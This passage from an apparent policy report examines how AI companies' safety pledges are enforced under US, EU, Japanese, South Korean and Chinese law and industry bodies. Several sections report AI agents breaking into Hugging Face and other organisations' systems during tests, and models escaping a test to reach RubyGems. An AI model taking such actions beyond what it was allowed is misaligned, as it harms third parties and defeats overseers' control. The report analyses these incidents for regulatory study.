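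State false-advertising law can apply to statements that don't look like advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, and that a private citizen could sue over it as false advertising. Nike settled the next year. California has since limited such suits to people who lost money or property. Few users of a badly tested model could show such a loss unless something went wrong.

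Attorneys general don't have that difficulty. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The case should help show how specific a claim about AI safety must be before a court will call it deceptive.

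Deception law gives companies a reason to make vague pledges, because a broken promise isn't automatically a lie. A company that says it tests every model before release has made a false statement if it then releases an untested one. If it says only that it aims to test every model, a plaintiff would probably have to show that it never meant to. A lawyer advising a company on the December deadlines would therefore much prefer a pledge to "aim to hold" a committee meeting over a pledge to "hold" one.

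### Investors and directors

Courts draw a similar line when investors sue. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record. A federal court let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. But in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a suit over an insurer's general statements that it took compliance seriously, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on them.

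The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue it over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive anyone. According to Duball, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The prospectus also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Such warnings protect the company, because investors can hardly complain that it hid a danger it disclosed. Securities law therefore encourages companies to disclose dangers but doesn't require them to reduce those dangers. It also does little about a skipped safety test if skipping it raises the share price.

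Corporate law may do more for the accord's fourth layer. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million.

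An AI company that sets up a safety committee is less exposed to the complaint that its board failed to monitor safety. But once the auditor reports a serious fault, the directors can no longer claim they didn't know, and shareholders may sue them if they do nothing. Proving bad faith is still hard. Even so, this change in directors' liability may be the accord's most practical legal effect, and nothing in the coverage suggests the White House intended it.

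### Suits over actual harm

A company can also face a lawsuit that doesn't depend on its pledges. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action allege that the break-in violated California's computer-fraud statute, and argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI. California also sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

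Pledges can still serve as evidence in such lawsuits. A company that promised to stop its models from hacking other systems can't easily claim that nobody foresaw the danger. Its competitors' promises may also help a court decide what a careful developer would have done. But the suits come after the damage, and a court would struggle to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

### State laws on frontier AI

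California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, comes closest to making a pledge enforceable. Since January 2026, it has required large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Each company writes its own framework, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but if it fails to follow that framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

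The attorney general can also act against a developer that makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, which helps expose breaches that outsiders can't see. If a company wrote the accord's four layers into its California framework, it would be legally as well as morally obliged to follow them.

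The company could later weaken the framework, though, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for one violation is also less than a day's revenue, even for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold and takes in about $1.4 million a day. Bad publicity or an investors' lawsuit based on the attorney general's findings would probably hurt more.

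New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028. The attorney general will presumably enforce it, as in the other two states. An auditor hired under the accord reports to a company that could have chosen not to hire one, but from 2028 a large frontier developer that stops its audits will be breaking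 Illinois law.

Congress has already considered overriding state AI rules, and a federal statute could replace these three laws with stricter rules or with none. As long as the laws survive, they let officials outside the federal executive act on a breach. Unlike the White House, state attorneys general have no obvious reason to excuse a company because the country is in a race with China.

### Antitrust

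Competitors who want to police each other's safety risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute, the FTC and the states can sue, and customers who overpaid can claim three times their losses.

The danger depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing details of a new way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards leaves each company free to compete. An agreement not to release stronger models before next summer restricts what customers can buy, much as the Japanese steelmakers' quotas did. An agreement to release nothing until it has passed a common test falls in between.

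Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Official encouragement does not guarantee protection either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies were not immune just because federal officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Japan's courts reached a similar result 40 years later in the oil cartel cases. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they have reason to choose their agenda carefully.

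On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks difficult to prove. Executives who voice the same opinion haven't necessarily made an agreement, and companies may lawfully join in asking the government for a rule that would slow them all down. But even a weak suit is expensive to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of discussions about the pace of AI development.

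Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, since companies can probably exchange technical warnings without a waiver but would take a serious antitrust risk by agreeing to pause together.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators gave similar guidance in 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such guidance is quick to issue and doesn't protect companies that fix prices. However, it doesn't bind courts or private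 plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' suit. Only Congress could prevent such a suit, and an exemption broad enough to cover a joint pause would also make it easier for established companies to work together to hold back newcomers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The 2023 commitments included a promise to create or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the White House announced the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes descriptions of good practice and helps fund safety research. Since 2025, it has also run an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

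The forum can set conditions for joining, and it expects members to show a commitment to safety. It cannot inspect an unreleased model, fine a company that breaks a pledge, or make a member run a test. It could presumably ask a member to leave, but the member would lose little except access to the shared information. No insurer or regulator gives the forum's opinion as much weight as the nuclear institute's grades carry.

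Antitrust law would complicate any attempt to strengthen the forum. The threat of expulsion would work best if companies needed membership to do business, but that is also when courts are more suspicious of an association that expels a competitor. American law therefore makes it hard for the forum to gain the kind of power that Streeck and Schmitter described in Europe, unless Congress or a regulator gives it a public role.

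### For and against relying on voluntary pledges

Supporters of the accord see it as a sensible start. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves questions unanswered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

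The best argument for the accord is probably speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, while Illinois won't require audits until 2028. They can also revise their standards as models change, without waiting for a legislature. Trump instead argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a reasonable objection to government inspectors, but it applies equally to the outside auditors the accord relies on.

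Companies sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. The day before the accord was signed, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But the accord can't have caused the halt, which came after months of embarrassing incidents.

Critics think self-policing doesn't change developers' incentives. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to, so full compliance might change little.

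According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. The voluntary accord's internal team and board committee should make such warnings harder to ignore. But the managers who ignored the earlier concerns would still help decide how much authority the internal team has, and the accord gives nobody outside the company a right to find out whether warnings are being ignored.

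## What European, Japanese and South Korean AI pledges say, and what stands behind them

The European Union's main AI pledge is a voluntary code attached to a law with large fines. This is called co-regulation, in which industry helps write or apply a code and public law gives the code legal effect. Japan and South Korea have also passed AI laws since 2024, but Japan's law has no fines, and South Korea's fines are small and on hold. Many of the leading models in all three places come from American companies, which have less to fear from a local ministry or trade association than domestic firms do.

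### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what assessing and reducing the risk means in practice. Legislators left the details to a code of practice.

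The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, as they explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety chapter with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops and therefore more influence than everyone else.

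The Code came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that following the Code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

The Code differs considerably from the bargains between states and associations that Streeck and Schmitter described. Developers had a say in the rules, but no industry association negotiated for them, and none disciplines a company that breaks the Code. Officials kept enforcement for themselves. The nearest equivalent to such an association is a taskforce of signatories, which is supposed to help companies apply the Code consistently and is chaired by the Commission's AI Office.

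### What the safety chapter requires

The Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, but the safety and security chapter is the longest. It applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises its ten commitments, which amount to the following process:

1. **Write a framework.** The company explains how it will manage risks, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and notifies the AI Office.
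2. **Identify the risks.** It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others.
3. **Analyse them.** It tests the model, works out how each harm might happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
4. **Decide whether to proceed.** If any risk is above the accepted level, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis.
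5. **Report to the AI Office.** Before putting the model on the market, it sends a report justifying its conclusion that the risks are acceptable.
6. **Keep watching.** It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

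The Code shares a weakness with the Seoul commitments in that each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. But the company must set measurable risk levels before it knows how a particular model performs. CSET considers this critical because the company can't then relax the levels to suit a release date. The company must also justify its decision in writing to an official body that can ask for more evidence.

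The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. CSET regrets these limits. With so little published, customers and journalists will have trouble catching a company that breaks the Code, so that task falls mostly to the AI Office and to employees willing to report their employer.

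The promise to protect models from theft does not cover any model less capable than one people can already download freely. As freely downloadable models improve, companies will have to protect fewer of their own.

### Who signed, and what they gained

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was slightly shorter.

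| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek |

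Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules. France's Mistral signed the whole Code but later received a low safety grade from outside assessors, so signing does not prove good practice.

Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, still have to obey the Act, and the Code is still a benchmark for them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show compliance by other adequate means and explain why those are enough, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

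For signatories, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code, which saves them paperwork and makes it clearer what officials expect. According to the Code's text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Act, only formal European standards bring a "presumption of conformity", so CSET's use of that term for the Code is too strong. The Commission must, however, take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

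A company deciding whether to sign the Code is already bound by the law and is choosing between two ways of obeying it. In Segerson and Miceli's model, by contrast, a company accepts a voluntary agreement to avoid a law. Signing is attractive if following the Code is little more burdensome than the alternative, which helps explain why so many large developers signed despite having complained about the Act. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, losing the easier treatment but keeping the same legal duties.

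### The Commission's powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, it has to wait until August 2027. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn.

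The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm WSGR. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, whereas California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

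Losing access to the EU market could cost a company even more than a fine. Suppose a company has €20 billion in annual sales, a quarter of them in the EU. The largest possible fine would be €600 million, but a year without EU sales would cost it €5 billion. The Commission would still hesitate to take the company's model off the market, because that would also hurt European businesses that had built products on it.

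The Commission also has a less drastic power that may prove more useful. If a company under scrutiny offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter without first finding a breach. An American regulator made Facebook's privacy promises binding in a similar way in 2012, but only after accusing the company of deception.

The Commission has few people to exercise these powers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's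 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law beginning to apply to large platforms, and Christoph thinks this led other platforms to take the rules more seriously. But the Commission didn't issue the first fine, €120 million against X, until December 2025, two years after it opened the case. AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

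### The first test

In August 2026 the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests concerned security, testing by outsiders and monitoring after release. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests.

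OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

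The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI can argue that it was running an internal evaluation, and the Commission can reply that the evaluation stopped being internal when agents entered someone else's computers. Neither argument is obviously right, because the Act describes real-world testing as something a company does deliberately, and nobody planned the break-in.

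The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers must manage systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. Gori told Soares that applying the AI Act to unreleased models raises complex questions, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

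Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies kept their commitments under the Code. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, and several of the Code's commitments cover a model's whole life. Such an examination would be a good test of co-regulation, because the pledge is clearer than the statute on the disputed point. But the Code's legal force comes from the Act, so if a court decided that the Act doesn't cover laboratory tests, the Commission probably couldn't fine anyone for breaking the Code during one.

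The companies may also have a defence based on timing. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although the duties had already applied for almost a year.

Incident reporting has already exposed a gap in the EU AI Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. A company that makes that judgment itself has an obvious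 incentive not to report.

### Japan: guidance without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to increase the development and use of AI in Japan. It requires companies to cooperate with government measures, but a company that refuses faces no fine. When someone uses AI in a way that harms people's rights or interests, officials can investigate and give the companies involved guidance or advice. They can also publish their findings, which may include a company's name.

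Japan's industry and communications ministries set out more detailed expectations in the AI Guidelines for Business, first published in April 2024. The guidelines contain ten principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and explain how these apply to companies that develop AI, offer it as a service or use it in their own work. They are also voluntary, but a court might consider them when deciding whether a company had been careless.

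Since 2024 Japan's industry ministry, the successor to MITI, has subsidised computing power for Japanese companies that train large models. A company hoping for next year's subsidy has a reason to comply with government requests, much as the spinning mills did when MITI allocated their cotton. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic get their computing power elsewhere, so the subsidy gives the ministry no leverage over them.

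The Japanese government's dealings with OpenAI over Sora 2 show how this works with a foreign company. OpenAI released the video generator on 30 September 2025, and users immediately made many videos of characters from Japanese cartoons and games. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to do anything that might infringe copyright. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for AI strategy, called manga and anime "irreplaceable treasures", and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, indicated that the government might use the AI Promotion Act if the problem continued.

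On 3 October, a week before Kiuchi's public remarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that copyright owners would get more control over whether Sora could generate their characters. He mentioned Japan's creative output in particular, but American film studios and talent agencies were also angry at the time and were much more likely to sue. The Japanese request can't have prompted the announcement, though it may have encouraged OpenAI to go further than it otherwise would have.

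The Content Overseas Distribution Association, an industry association whose members include Studio Ghibli, also wrote to OpenAI in late October and asked it to stop training on its members' works without permission. The association has no authority over AI companies, and OpenAI had never joined it, but it had some influence because its members own the copyrights and can sue.

Japanese officials had a harder time with X in January 2026, when users were getting its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. The Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible, complained that the company hadn't replied and said the government would consider legal measures. X had announced new restrictions on such images a day or two earlier. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating,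 so Japan's request was probably a small part of the pressure.

Neither case involved a catastrophic risk, and in both, anyone online could see the harm. A company could more easily ignore a request to run a costly test on an unreleased model, and its compliance would be harder to check. Japan's government could still refuse to buy from an uncooperative company, and its Digital Agency had announced a partnership with OpenAI the same week the Sora dispute began. But the Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to treat a company worse because it refused guidance, so they would need another reason not to buy from it.

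### South Korea: a law with a grace period

The 2024 summit produced the Seoul AI Business Pledge as well as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung and Naver signed. Fourteen companies joined the pledge, including Samsung, Naver, Kakao, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its promises about responsible development, innovation and sharing the benefits of AI are broad, and few are precise enough for anyone to tell when a company has broken them.

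Naver's own safety framework is more specific. The company published it in June 2024, well before the deadline set at the Seoul summit. It promised to evaluate its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their capabilities had grown sixfold. With this schedule, outsiders can at least ask whether Naver ran each quarter's evaluation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label its output. Those offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare and energy, must manage its risks and keep people in charge of it. Developers of the most powerful models must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These last duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times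 the EU's threshold, that also meet conditions on how advanced and risky they are.

The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company can incur it by failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation. A company that skips a risk assessment can therefore be fined only if the ministry discovers the omission and orders the company to fix it, and the company disobeys.

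The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes even these fines. During that time, it would mostly advise companies and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. For now, South Korea's law works rather like Japan's, except that companies know they may be fined later.

The South Korean government's influence over developers goes beyond its power to fine them. In 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies including Naver, LG and SK Telecom, to compete for scarce AI chips and other public support to build a national model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's team, partly over doubts about how much of the model was Naver's own work. The government could easily make safety testing a condition of receiving chips. But it also badly wants the competition to produce an impressive model, so it is less likely to insist on a test that causes a long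 delay.

The law requires foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if they pass any of several thresholds, such as a million daily users in the country. This gives officials someone to contact and a place to send orders.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Japan has also tried to make pledges comparable across borders. During its 2023 presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct that October. The code sets out eleven kinds of action for developers of advanced AI, including testing models before release, reporting their limits and investing in security.

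In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, protect their models and deal with incidents. The OECD publishes the answers and expects companies to update them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and SoftBank.

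The common questions make it easier to compare companies that would otherwise describe their practices in their own terms. If one says that independent experts test every major model and another says only that it values external input, a reader can notice the difference and ask about it. The published answers are also definite statements that a court or regulator can later cite against the company.

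The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true, and it can't penalise a company for a false or evasive one. A company can also leave out anything embarrassing. The framework therefore helps mainly to make pledges more precise, and only a little to detect broken ones. A Chinese official who read all the reports would have no more reason to believe them than to believe the companies' own websites.

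### Does access to the market do all the work?

Someone could reasonably object that organised business has little to do with whether AI safety pledges are kept. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A German or Japanese business association can't expel OpenAI from anything it values, and subsidies for domestic companies don't affect it. On this view, companies do what the EU wants because they want to sell to its about 450 million residents, many of them fairly rich. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based.

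Two privacy cases support the objection. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns, then restored them in April with a revised policy. Neither regulator needed an association, and Italy and South Korea are both much smaller markets than the EU.

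However, these companies made fairly cheap changes to get back into a market. If a regulator demanded something expensive, such as delaying a model worldwide, a company might prefer to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. CSET thinks a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe because training is so expensive, but the developer can release the same model everywhere else and bring it to Europe later or never. Control over market access also gives officials little influence over a model that a company uses only internally.

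Associations and independent experts may still improve the rules that the EU enforces through access to its market. With a few dozen staff, the AI Office would have struggled to write detailed testing requirements alone, and developers would probably have fought the requirements harder if they had not helped draft them. But under the coordinated model, association members would discipline one another, and this has not happened in European AI so far. Germany's Aleph Alpha signed the Code as an individual company, just as Amazon did.

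A rival government might trust an American company's pledge more if European officials were checking it. The White House can forgive a company for breaking a promise made to the White House, but it has no authority to make the Commission forgive one. It can only apply pressure, for example through trade. The rival would still have to rely on the officials' conclusions, because the companies' detailed reports are confidential. The Act also exempts AI that is exclusively for military or national security purposes, the uses that would worry a rival most.

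## What Chinese AI pledges say, and what stands behind them

Chinese AI companies make most of their safety pledges through bodies with close ties to the ministries that regulate them. The pledges carry no penalties of their own, but a company that ignores one is also ignoring officials who have other powers over it. China also has binding AI rules, which are strict about political content and protecting children but cover catastrophic risks much less.

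### The commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed six AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and works with some of the bodies described here. The signatories included the large companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the state-owned telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers at Seoul had approached Chinese companies besides Zhipu, but none of the others signed.

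The AI Industry Alliance, an industry association launched in 2017, organised the pledge. It had 1,439 member organisations by February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The alliance is closely tied to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to China's industry ministry. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is the alliance's secretary-general. A former vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee. Unlike a German employers' association, the alliance seems to get its authority mostly from the ministry.

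In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies make several promises similar to those made in Seoul seven months earlier. Both texts cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find how it can fail.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks from training through to release | Red-team models before releasing or updating them |
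| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams |
| Risk levels | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Set "realistic" risk baselines |
| Stopping | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | No promise |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by a fixed date, and share confidential details with trusted actors | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, uses and limits, with no date |
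| Open-source models | No specific promise | Take "appropriate" safety measures |

The Chinese promise about safety teams is slightly easier to check, since an outsider can at least ask who the leader is. For large models, the testing promise gives priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could test all of these without testing whether its model helps someone make a biological weapon. The text comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk in its promise of research, which mentions "uncontrollable elements" in robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

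Two of the six commitments are about protecting data and computer infrastructure, which they cover in more detail than the Seoul text does. This is partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

The largest difference from the Seoul commitments is that the Chinese text contains no promise to stop. Companies set their own risk baselines, as the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, but the Chinese text doesn't specify what happens when a model crosses one. Some of the wording is identical, so Singer thinks the drafters drew directly on the Seoul commitments. If so, they knew about the promise to stop and left it out. Singer suggests that the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have looked too restrictive.

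### Who checks

The commitments place companies under "the oversight of all stakeholders" but don't assign that oversight to anyone in particular. In practice, the academy took it on. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. Concordia AI took this follow-up as a sign that the academy was serious, but noted that the commitments had no binding enforcement.

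In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other major signatories disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. That is quick for a voluntary programme. But the companies were describing their own conduct, and the academy had mainly asked about teams, datasets and methods, all of which a company can have and still release a dangerous model.

The academy could check some of these accounts because it also tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies register for the tests, and the academy runs them, issues certificates and publishes results. In July 2025 the academy released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The evaluations focused on writing code, and rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk and three low-risk, with one in the safest category.

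But most of the academy's published results are anonymous. The academy reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to manipulate it. Because the model wasn't named, customers couldn't avoid it and foreign governments couldn't tell whose pledge was in doubt. America's nuclear inspectors also keep their reports confidential, but insurers and other operators see the grades and act on them. It is much less clear who acts on the academy's results.

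The tests have also been slow to reach the most severe risks. The results the academy published during 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 included only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI couldn't tell when the rest would follow.

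### The disputed framework of July 2025

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the academy and several other institutions launched a revised text, the China AI Safety and Development Association's (CnAISDA) *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* ("China AI safety commitments framework", 2025). The framework largely repeats the first five commitments, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh on international cooperation.

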